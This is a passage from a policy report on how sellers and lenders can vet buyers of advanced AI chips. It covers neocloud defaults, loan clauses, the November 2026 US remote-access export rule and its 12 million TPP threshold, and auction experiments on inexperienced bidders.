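CoreWeave's chief executive replied that its order backlog more than covers its debts. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* cites Deutsche Bank's estimate that the backlog exceeds $100 billion, about two-thirds of it from customers with good credit ratings. That is a strength, but CoreWeave must build and equip the data centres before it can collect most of this money. Analysts quoted by The Daily Upside expect it to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027 to the end of the decade.

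Forecasts for the whole industry are gloomier, but they don't all predict defaults. Gartner calculated that AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but that AI revenue will reach only $3.6 trillion. Because of this gap, it expects eight in ten neoclouds to lose their independence, some through mergers.

Elon Musk also predicted failures among the 200 or so neoclouds. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* points out that his company SpaceX competes with them. Executives at Nvidia, Nebius and the neocloud Iren have said that demand is strong, but they too benefit from being believed. Huang added that the industry lacked capital rather than customers. Even so, a shortage of capital could leave a company unable to repay a loan that is about to fall due.

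### What happens to the chips

Chips rarely go straight to a warehouse after a default. Ryan Hoffman of Credit Benchmark told Kulp that he expected a typical restructuring, in which creditors change the terms of the debt and customers notice little. Gartner's Mark McDonald said the assets might be sold or come under new control. The chips may therefore stay in the same racks while someone new decides who can use them.

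If creditors do want to remove the hardware, they need more than a claim on it, because it often stands in someone else's building. Mondaq's *Financing GPUs And Data Center Equipment In Canada* advises lenders to get agreements in advance from the landlord and the landlord's mortgage lender, allowing them to enter the site, inspect the equipment and take it away. Delay is expensive because the chips lose value while the parties argue.

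Feeley expects the most valuable assets of failed neoclouds to be their sites and grid connections. If he is right, an acquirer may keep the site and sell the older chips in batches, so dozens of unvetted owners could replace a single vetted one.

The lender can change as well. The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount* reports that the bank sold its part of an $18 billion construction loan for a site in New Mexico at around 85 cents on the dollar. The buyer of a loan secured on chips gains the right to seize them if the borrower defaults, and a distressed-debt fund may be more eager than a bank to sell the chips quickly.

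A forced sale is a good opportunity for smugglers. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s cost about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. Suppose a lender is still owed $800,000 on such a rack. It loses $200,000 if it sells at the international price, but a dealer who plans to send the rack to China can offer $900,000 and still expect a large profit. The lender may not know why the dealer is offering so much, and it has a financial reason not to ask.

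Some sellers are ready to serve such a trade. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) describes an advertisement offering Russian buyers 80 servers, supposedly from a Malaysian warehouse. The investigators who found it could not confirm that any restricted chips had reached Russia, and the reseller may not have had the servers.

### Loans and chips after the November rule

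The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gave lenders a strong reason to ask who uses the chips they finance. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Existing data centres of that kind have 90 days to get a licence.

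Lenders quickly paused several deals. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* and The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* carry Bloomberg's reporting on most of them. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* covers the Indonesian company Zankore.

| Borrower | Loan | Expected users | Lenders' response |
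|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others | Some delayed it to make further checks |
| Zankore | $3.1 billion | American financial technology firms | Stopped spreading it among more banks |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Paused work; some bankers called it dead |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank withdrew and others asked questions |
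| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined |

Lenders already knew that Chinese companies would use most of these facilities, because their rent was to repay the loans. The lenders stopped lending when the law put that rent at risk. A lender can therefore be good at investigating a buyer's customers, but it will act on what it learns mainly when its own money or legal position is at risk.

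Zankore's loan stalled even though all its customers were American. Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold computing power for six years, but the parties had not settled the terms, and S&P had said it might lower Nvidia's credit rating. According to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, banks also wanted to know whether the chips could lawfully enter Indonesia and stay in use there. Across Asia-Pacific, data centres still borrowed $36.9 billion between January and early December, 45% more than in 2025.

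Companies also began looking for new buyers for thousands of B300 chips, according to a CNBC report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. CNBC's sources said the chips were apparently meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, so many may never have been used. Although these were not default sales, they show how one event can make many owners want to sell at once, when rents are falling and lawful buyers can wait for a better price.

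### Vetting the next holder

The contract should settle who may receive the chips before anyone has a reason to sell them in a hurry. A seller could ask for these clauses:

- The buyer may not sell, lease or pledge the chips unless the recipient passes the same checks as the buyer.
- The buyer must report any change in who owns or controls it, and the seller may stop deliveries and support until it has vetted the new owner.
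- A lender may seize the chips after a default but may sell them only to a vetted buyer. The seller must answer within, say, ten working days, or offer to buy the chips back at an independent valuation.
- Anyone who buys the loan accepts the same restrictions.
- The buyer keeps a list of serial numbers and locations, and its landlord agrees in advance to let the lender and an inspector in.

The seller, the buyer and the lender should all sign the clauses that affect them, because an agreement between the buyer and the seller generally does not bind the lender.

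US rules now contain a version of this idea. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that an exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that the recipient may need one if it later starts serving restricted companies. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, says the licence requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original shipment. *New AI Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, adds that transfers within the five named countries also need a licence unless the end user or its parent is based in the United States. A bank that lends against chips in Malaysia should therefore find out before lending whether it would need a licence to take them over, and who could lawfully buy them.

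Lenders already accept clauses that protect their own money. AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre company, had to refinance its loans if anyone bought control of it, according to Bloomberg's *AirTrunk’s Owners Said to Seek A Waiver From Current Lenders*. The lenders could waive this requirement, and in 2024 the owners planned to ask them to. A vetting clause would offer little protection if the lender alone could waive it, so a waiver must also require the consent of the seller or a regulator.

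The November rule has made lenders more willing to add conditions. A lawyer at Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower shows a licence, and that data centres may ask customers to name the final users and report changes of ownership. Katten advises lenders to treat breaches of export rules as defaults. It advises data-centre owners to ban resale to restricted countries and reserve the right to audit.

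It's less clear that lenders would let a chip seller veto a resale. They will worry that the seller might use the veto to keep second-hand chips off the market and protect its sales of new ones. Requiring the seller to decide quickly and to buy back any chips whose resale it blocks would address much of this worry. The restriction should also cost an honest lender little, since the law already forbids selling to smugglers, who would pay the most.

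Competition for borrowers may still weaken these clauses. An asset manager quoted in Investing News Network's *The Digital Power Plant* said that 70% of private loans now have few conditions protecting the lender, and that lenders recover 57 cents on the dollar when these loans default, compared with 66 cents for loans with stronger conditions. The conditions may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of loan probably go to different kinds of borrower. But if lenders will give up their own protections to win business, they are unlikely to insist on terms that mainly protect others.

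### Do capital tests entrench large firms?

Any test of a buyer's wealth favours large, established companies. Musk said that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. That group includes most neoclouds but not SpaceX, Microsoft or Google. If chip sellers applied the same standard, a few large companies would end up with most of the computing power, and a small company that could run a data centre well would have no chance to prove it.

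Founders can also lose control of their company when they have to raise a down payment. Executives at Compute Labs told Investing News Network that neoclouds have to sell large stakes to venture investors to afford the down payments that banks require. Compute Labs has an interest in promoting its own ways to finance chips, but the problem is real. A seller's test of a buyer's capital can therefore lead to changes of ownership, which then need vetting.

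A small laboratory that holds valuable model weights could buy liability insurance instead of keeping millions of dollars in reserve, if an insurer is willing to inspect its security and charge less for good practice. Insurance against non-payment works less well for weakly funded neoclouds in late 2026. If insuring CoreWeave's debt costs 13% a year, a smaller company with less reliable customers is unlikely to pay less.

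Staged delivery is more promising. Suppose a neocloud wants 10,000 chips at $40,000 each and the seller requires a 20% deposit. The neocloud would need $80 million upfront for the whole $400 million order. If the seller delivers in ten batches, the neocloud needs $8 million for the first and can put some of its earnings from each batch towards the next. The seller never has more than one batch unpaid, and can check that each batch is installed and in use before sending the next.

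Delivery in batches makes the buyer wait for some of its chips. Newer chips may be on sale by the time the later batches arrive, and until then the buyer can't serve a customer that needs all 10,000 chips at once to train a model. The seller could shorten the wait by making each batch larger than the last as the buyer proves reliable. The seller should also fix the price and delivery dates in advance, or a large competitor could outbid the small buyer for the later batches.

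## Requiring experience or a track record

Delivering chips in stages lets a small company prove itself, but many sellers want some proof before the first delivery. They usually ask for "experience", which can mean years in business, past work of the same kind, qualified staff, or a record of keeping to conditions. A company can have one of these without the others. Megaspeed, for instance, was an old company but new to AI data centres.

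| Kind of experience | What it could predict | How a buyer proves it | How a buyer fakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in business | That the company will not fail at once | Company register, tax filings | Buys a dormant company |
| Past work of the same kind | Realistic forecasts and a working site | Visits to earlier sites, calls to former tenants | Claims a parent's or partner's projects |
| Qualified staff | Competent operation and security | Employment contracts, interviews | Lists consultants who never start work |
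| Record of keeping to conditions | Care over who uses the chips | Past inspection reports, counts of serial numbers | Behaves well until a large order arrives |

A company's age predicts little, though it is the easiest sign of experience to check. Past work is more useful, provided it resembles the new work. For example, a neocloud that began as a cryptocurrency miner knows how to power and cool thousands of machines. But miners run their own machines, so mining experience is little evidence of whether the company can supervise customers who rent its machines.

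Qualified staff matter most for security, but they can resign the day after the sale. The contract should therefore name the key people and require the buyer to report if any of them leave.

A record of complying with conditions is the only one of the four that bears directly on diversion. It counts only if someone was checking, because a company that has never been inspected also has a clean record. A seller should therefore ask how many inspections the buyer has passed as well as whether it has any violations.

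### What practice teaches bidders

Economists have used laboratory auctions to test whether bidders learn to avoid the winner's curse with practice. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes the usual design. The experimenter draws an item's value at random and gives each bidder a private estimate, which may be too high or too low by up to a known amount. The highest bidder pays their bid and receives the item's value. Bidders start with some cash and must stop if they run out.

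If the estimates can be wrong by up to $12, the highest of four will be $7.20 too high on average, and the highest of seven will be $9 too high. In general, the highest of n estimates will be too high by an average of (n − 1)/(n + 1) times the maximum error. Bidders who want to avoid losing money must bid at least that far below their estimates.

Inexperienced bidders tend to bid too much. In one set of experiments, winners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over their first nine auctions, when rational bidders would have gained $1.90, and four in ten participants went bankrupt.

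*The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1986) studied bidders who had already taken part in at least one such auction experiment. In groups of three or four, they made $4.32 per auction, a little over half the profit predicted by theory. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost 54 cents per auction, because they raised their bids when they faced more rivals instead of becoming more cautious. People with at least two earlier sessions mostly avoided losses, but still earned much less than they could have.

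EconPort's *Winner's Curse in First-Price Auctions* summarises a later experiment in which people could choose not to bid. Experienced bidders coped well in groups of three to eight, but the winner's curse remained a significant problem with 12 potential bidders. So a neocloud that forecast rents well when it had few rivals may do worse once many others compete for the same tenants.

Learning explains only part of the improvement. *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1989) reports that average profits turned positive partly because the worst bidders had gone bankrupt. A seller choosing among established firms need not know which cause mattered more, since the survivors are a better risk either way. For newcomers, the presence of both causes is a reason to start with small orders, so that some firms can learn and the others lose little if they fail.

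The economists Hansen and Lott suggested that participants may have been overbidding as a deliberate gamble, like the chip buyer with a 10% deposit, because they could not lose more than their starting cash. But Kagel and Levin found that 48 of 50 bidders always had enough cash to make such a gamble unprofitable. Lind and Plott ran another experiment in which participants agreed to work off any debts by photocopying and running errands, and the results were largely the same. The overbidding therefore seems to have been a mistake.

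Better information can partly replace experience. When the experimenters announced the lowest of the private estimates, the most optimistic bidders in the larger groups became more cautious, and the seller's revenue fell by $1.79 per auction. By the same logic, a chip maker could protect newcomers from overpaying by giving them reliable data on rents, but it might then sell fewer chips. An independent source, such as a lender or a public agency, would have less reason to withhold the data.

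### Twenty years' experience in a different setting

In business, experience seldom comes from repeating exactly the same task. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) tested construction executives with an average of more than 20 years in the industry. All but one had spent many years preparing bids. The executives and a comparison group of economics students bid to supply an item of uncertain cost. The lowest bidder won, as in bidding for a building contract, and earned the bid minus the actual cost.

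With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction and the students lost 37 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, about two-thirds of the winning bids were too low to cover the cost the winner should have expected. The executives' losses grew when the number of bidders rose to seven.

Only five executives took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. But they apparently took it seriously. They asked relevant questions and adjusted their bids to their estimates, and they could expect to earn nearly $100 over three hours if they bid well.

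Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own market but not in the laboratory. After hearing the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" On a real job, the answer would help a builder decide how badly the firm needed the work. Builders can also recover some losses by renegotiating a contract, which they could not do in the laboratory.

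A seller should therefore look for past work that closely matches the proposed purchase. A company that has rented 1,000 chips by the hour hasn't shown that it can forecast rents for a five-year project with 20,000. Dyer and colleagues expected the winner's curse to be worst in new markets and in those where many participants come and go, and the neocloud business in 2026 fits both descriptions.

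A company can also fail to learn from its own past. Kagel and Levin point out that employees often change jobs before anyone knows whether their bids were profitable. They also relay a story from a geologist at a large oil company. When the bidding department began offering less relative to the geologists' estimates, and so won fewer drilling sites, the geologists raised their estimates because they wanted to keep drilling.

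A seller could ask a neocloud for the rent and occupancy forecasts it made for its last project and compare them with the actual results. The seller should also find out whether the people who made those forecasts still work there. This would take an afternoon, and the seller would learn more from it than from the company's age.

### How prequalification affects price

Public bodies that commission roads and buildings often require contractors to show suitable experience and resources before they may bid. This prequalification can prevent failed contracts, but it also reduces competition.

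Suppose contractors' costs are spread evenly between 80 and 120, and the price falls in an open auction until only one contractor remains. The winner then receives roughly the second-lowest cost. With seven contractors, this price averages 90. If an experience condition excludes three of them without regard to their costs, the average price rises to 96.

If a failed contract costs the public body 60, the condition has to reduce the chance of failure by at least ten percentage points to be worth the extra 6. The reduction would have to be larger if the excluded newcomers tended to be the cheapest bidders. The result also depends heavily on whether new bidders replace the excluded firms, as with the reserved timber sales.

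To judge the benefit of requiring experience, an agency should compare final costs with winning bids as well as count abandoned contracts. Builders interviewed by Dyer and colleagues described large losses on individual projects, some of which firms could reduce by renegotiating. A contractor that bid too low may therefore finish the job at a higher price, and an agency that counts only abandoned contracts may misjudge the benefit because it misses these increases.

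A chip maker with more orders than chips, by contrast, loses no revenue by refusing a newcomer, because it can sell the same chips at the same price to the next company in the queue. A wrongful refusal harms the newcomer and its would-be customers rather than the chip maker, which therefore has little reason to reconsider its requirement for experience or a track record until orders slow down. It may then relax the requirement too far.

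### Lists of pre-approved buyers

Pre-approving buyers saves the seller and the government from repeating the same checks at every sale. The US Data Center Validated End-User programme began offering this approval to data centres abroad in October 2024. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* explains that exporters could send advanced chips to an approved data centre without a separate licence for each shipment. The data centre first had to pass a review of its physical security and cybersecurity, and then file reports.

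Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) had to approve each applicant, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. The host country's government might also have to give assurances and help arrange on-site reviews. Such a process costs a small data centre nearly as much as a large one, so it favours large operators even if the criteria don't mention size.

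The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have made approval much more valuable. It limited the total computing power that dozens of countries could import. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) noted that an approved company could obtain more than six times the amount otherwise allowed to its entire country, while companies without approval would compete for the national quota. This would have rewarded honest companies for improving their security, but it would also have given dishonest ones good reason to buy or invent a track record.

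The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the plan and formally withdrew it in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the same rule ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme.

The new rule depends more on where a company is headquartered than on its record. It exempts American companies, so a new American neocloud can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company that has run data centres there for ten years cannot. Exempt sales still require monthly reports, according to Katten. The United Arab Emirates is the only destination where the rule still relies on a form of pre-approval, with an exception for transactions involving only certain approved entities.

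A company's headquarters is easier to check than its competence, and American courts can reach an American parent company. But qualifying for the exemption does not show that a company can secure its chips, and a hidden buyer could use an American front company, as prosecutors allege happened in the Florida case.

### Approved chip designers

BIS keeps a different list for companies that design chips. A company that can't buy restricted AI chips might design its own and hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce them. The designer could understate a chip's performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry from examining the design. Another firm could combine several modest chips into a powerful one after they leave the foundry.

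The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that a foundry's advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips, unless one of several exceptions applies. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's description of a chip. The first list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. Officials chose them by considering each company's past purchases of advanced chips, its compliance with export rules, any doubts about its ownership, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion.

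Under the criteria, a company can apply if it has made a chip before or has "credible plans" to make one. A refusal by BIS creates no new licence requirement and does not prevent a later approval. Approved companies must promptly report any material change, and BIS can suspend or remove them.

A chip designer without approval may provisionally qualify as an "authorized" designer if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a listed country and has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. It must give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS each quarter along with the type and quantity of chips sold. The foundry also completes a vetting form that asks, for example, whether anyone seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

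The 2025 rule also let an unproven designer rely on someone else's record. If an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product had few enough transistors, the foundry could treat it as unrestricted. This is often a good substitute for experience, because an independent party can measure the product and no one has to trust the designer. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways certain designers could avoid the presumption.

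The conditions for provisional status were originally due to become stricter in April 2026. After that, a designer would have needed to apply for full approval, and its provisional status would have ended 180 days after it applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. The agency expected the delay to result in 20 more approved designers.

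The 180-day limit stops a company from relying on provisional status for years, but an honest designer could lose its status because officials were slow. It would be fairer to let the status continue until BIS decides, with a limit on how many chips the designer may order in the meantime.

Holland & Knight warn that designers based in Israel cannot obtain provisional status, however strong their records, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

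### Partner schemes and public computers

Chip makers' partner schemes work as private lists of approved buyers. The conditions Huang described for neoclouds seeking Nvidia's financial help concern whether a company can run a business, but a lender or server maker may take partner status as evidence that the company is also honest. Partner status would be more useful to others if the chip maker published what it had checked, when, and whether it had since counted the partner's chips.

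Public computing programmes can help newcomers build a record without giving them hardware. A team that receives computing time, for instance through the US pilot programme mentioned earlier, can show that it ran the work it described, kept its accounts secure and used the time efficiently. If the team fails to do so, the programme loses some computing time but keeps the chips.

Such a programme can therefore require little experience for small grants of computing time, and results from earlier work for large ones. Requiring past supercomputer use from every applicant would exclude many of the people the programme is meant to help, and private sellers that rely on its records would then exclude them too.

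### Starting with a small allowance

A seller can apply the same approach to chips by limiting how many a new buyer may hold and raising the limit in stages as the buyer builds a record. To reach the next stage, the buyer would have to pay on time, install every chip, pass a count of serial numbers and identify its tenants.

The schedule below uses the chip prices from the earlier example, where an honest owner earns 10 per chip and diverting a chip brings in another 40.

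| Stage | Most chips the buyer may hold | Earliest start | Extra gain from diverting them all | Honest profit still to come from later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | At once | 8,000 | 158,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | After 6 months | 40,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | After 12 months | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | After 24 months | 640,000 | None |

If the seller always detects diversion and then stops selling to the buyer, a buyer interested only in profit will not divert its chips during the first two stages, because it would lose more in future profit than it would gain. By the third stage, diversion is more profitable than complying, and by the fourth the buyer can no longer earn a larger allowance.

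The schedule works less well if the seller detects only one diversion in four. A buyer who diverts at the second stage then gains 40,000 and loses an average of 37,500 in future profit, so diversion is already profitable. The seller can ask for a larger refundable deposit at each stage or make later increases smaller. It should also inspect established buyers at least as often as new ones, because the most trusted buyers have the most to gain from cheating under this schedule, and companies tend to relax their checks on customers they trust.

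A patient bad actor can buy 200 chips, use them honestly for six months, and continue until it is allowed to hold 16,000. This takes two years but loses it no money, since honest use is profitable. A hidden principal that wants computing power for a government may not care about losing future profit. A bad actor could also save time by buying a company that has already reached the fourth stage, or get more chips early on by setting up ten companies that each start at the first. The allowance should therefore drop back to an earlier stage when control of the company changes, and companies with the same owner or funder should share one allowance.

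Graduated allowances are also harder to apply to model weights, because a single copy gives the holder the whole model. A developer would have to start a newcomer on API access or on the weights of a less capable model.

### When to refuse newcomers altogether

Whether a seller should exclude newcomers depends on how many would cause harm, how much harm each would do, and whether a trial would reveal them. Suppose 100 newcomers apply for the full 16,000 chips, and four would misuse or mismanage them. If each of the other 96 would produce a benefit of 1, refusing everyone forgoes a total benefit of 96. Refusal is worthwhile only if the four would each do, on average, more than 24 times as much harm as each of the others would do good.

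Suppose each bad buyer causes harm of 30. Admitting everyone at once would produce a benefit of 96 and harm of 120, for a net loss of 24. If the seller instead starts everyone with 200 chips, one-eightieth of the full amount, the trial causes almost no loss. Suppose it exposes two of the four bad buyers. Admitting the other 98 buyers then produces a benefit of 96 and harm of 60, for a net gain of 36. But if all four bad buyers behave well during the trial, the seller later admits them all and the net loss is still 24.

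A trial is most useful when the seller mainly fears incompetence, because a company that can't run 200 chips properly can't easily hide it. It helps much less against front companies, which may be run by very competent people. To detect a front, the seller has to find out who owns and funds the company, even if it has a long record.

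## Vetting companies that buy or rent AI chips

A seller has to ask about a company's owners, funders and customers to find out who is behind it. In 2023, the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies do this routinely. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that the US government set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers but low enough to include anyone training a frontier model. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than restricting chip sales.

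In January 2024 the Commerce Department took up part of the idea, proposing that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The KYC duties that BIS imposed in November 2026 instead fall on companies that supply chips to data centres abroad or run those data centres. These duties depend on where a customer is headquartered as well as how much computing it uses.

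### Country caps

In January 2025, BIS tried to limit how many chips each country could have. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the UK, were exempt. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved applications until the country reached its cap. The standard cap was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

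A buyer needed no licence for orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. The largest cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build in most of the world. They would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

A cap limits how much computing power can leak through a country even if nobody can tell which buyers are dishonest. But it treats buyers arbitrarily. If two neoclouds in the same country each wanted 30,000 H100s, the first could have received all of them and the second only 20,000, even if the second had better security and a cleaner record.

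BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Kharon, the agency said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. There was no general replacement for 18 months.

### H200 chips for China

In the meantime, BIS relaxed its policy on some direct sales to China. Its default had been to refuse licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832.

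Several conditions concern the chips rather than the buyer. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received since the model went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or use foundry capacity that American customers need. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The testing takes place in the United States, so the 25% tariff applies.

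The other conditions require the exporter to vet the buyer. The exporter must describe to BIS the buyer's physical security and the know-your-customer (KYC) procedures the buyer uses to keep out forbidden remote users, such as armed forces and blacklisted companies. If the buyer intends to rent out the chips, the exporter must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are based there. The exporter must also verify that such a buyer won't pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

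A dishonest buyer could satisfy much of this on paper, because it describes its own checks and the exporter forwards the description. BIS promises to confirm the accuracy of certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it does not commit to visiting the buyer's site. It expected 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each, which is too little time to investigate a data centre's tenants.

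The relaxed policy applies only to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision.

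### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still rent chips. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly address renting. ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026, chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power it had in clusters large enough to train frontier models. That third was equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

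BIS's new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extends export controls to chip rental. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from places under a US arms embargo. These places include China, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore.

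This part of the rule covers data centres in any foreign country, even a friendly one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it makes no exception for those run by American companies. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to chips it rents in Malaysia could therefore rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.

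Holland & Knight explains that the rule also applies if a customer from an unlisted country trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A seller that checks only the company named on the rental contract may therefore miss the Chinese company the models are for.

The rule also makes it harder for a seller to benefit from not asking. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show it lacked such knowledge, a chip seller must now obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*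 (2026) describes this as due diligence "two layers deep", because the seller has to know its customer's customers.

Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for shoppers or social media users. A system that also generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Anyone relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten points out that the introduction to the rule contradicts the exemption, because it says data centres serving recommender systems may continue for only 90 days before they too need a licence.

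A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the tenants are. Bureau of Industry and Security officials consider the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must include the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination.

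The two parts apply independently. An American neocloud can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence under the five-country requirement, but the shipment still needs one if the site will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can rent out 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, but not 758.

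Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers, as the approximate figures from National Law Review show.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

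The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive each year without a licence. It is also far below the size of the largest rentals. If Megaspeed's 249 GB300 modules were standard racks, they totalled about 968 million TPP, or 80 times the threshold.

BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new threshold draw only about one megawatt before cooling. A seller can no longer assume a site is safe because it is small.

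An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting chips among "linked data centres", because the rule adds up their computing power. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole, whether they are connected by a dedicated cable or digitally over longer distances. Suppose a Chinese customer wants 3,000 H100s and the operator puts 600 in each of five linked data centres. Each site provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 47.5 million TPP, almost four times the limit.

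The operator could avoid this by actually disconnecting the sites, but then the customer would get five separate clusters of 600 chips instead of one of 3,000. That is a serious loss for anyone training a frontier model, because the chips have to work together, and ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable. The loss is much smaller for a company running a finished model for many users, because each site can run its own copy.

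A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, which might not know about each other's contracts. The customer would face the same technical problem, but no single contract would look suspicious. BIS could detect the pattern only by collecting and comparing records from all the companies.

Dividing a contract among several Chinese tenants at one site is less likely to work. WilmerHale say the count covers all such companies' access at the site. Katten say it covers computing power provided to a single company, and advise operators to track it by customer group. Until BIS settles the point, a careful operator should add up the computing power provided to all the tenants.

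### Working through a check

Suppose a young neocloud in Finland orders 2,000 B200 chips. Finland isn't one of the five countries, so whether the order needs a licence depends only on who the data centre's customers are. The seller can check the neocloud's identity, ultimate parent, funders, customers, intended workload and site, in that order.

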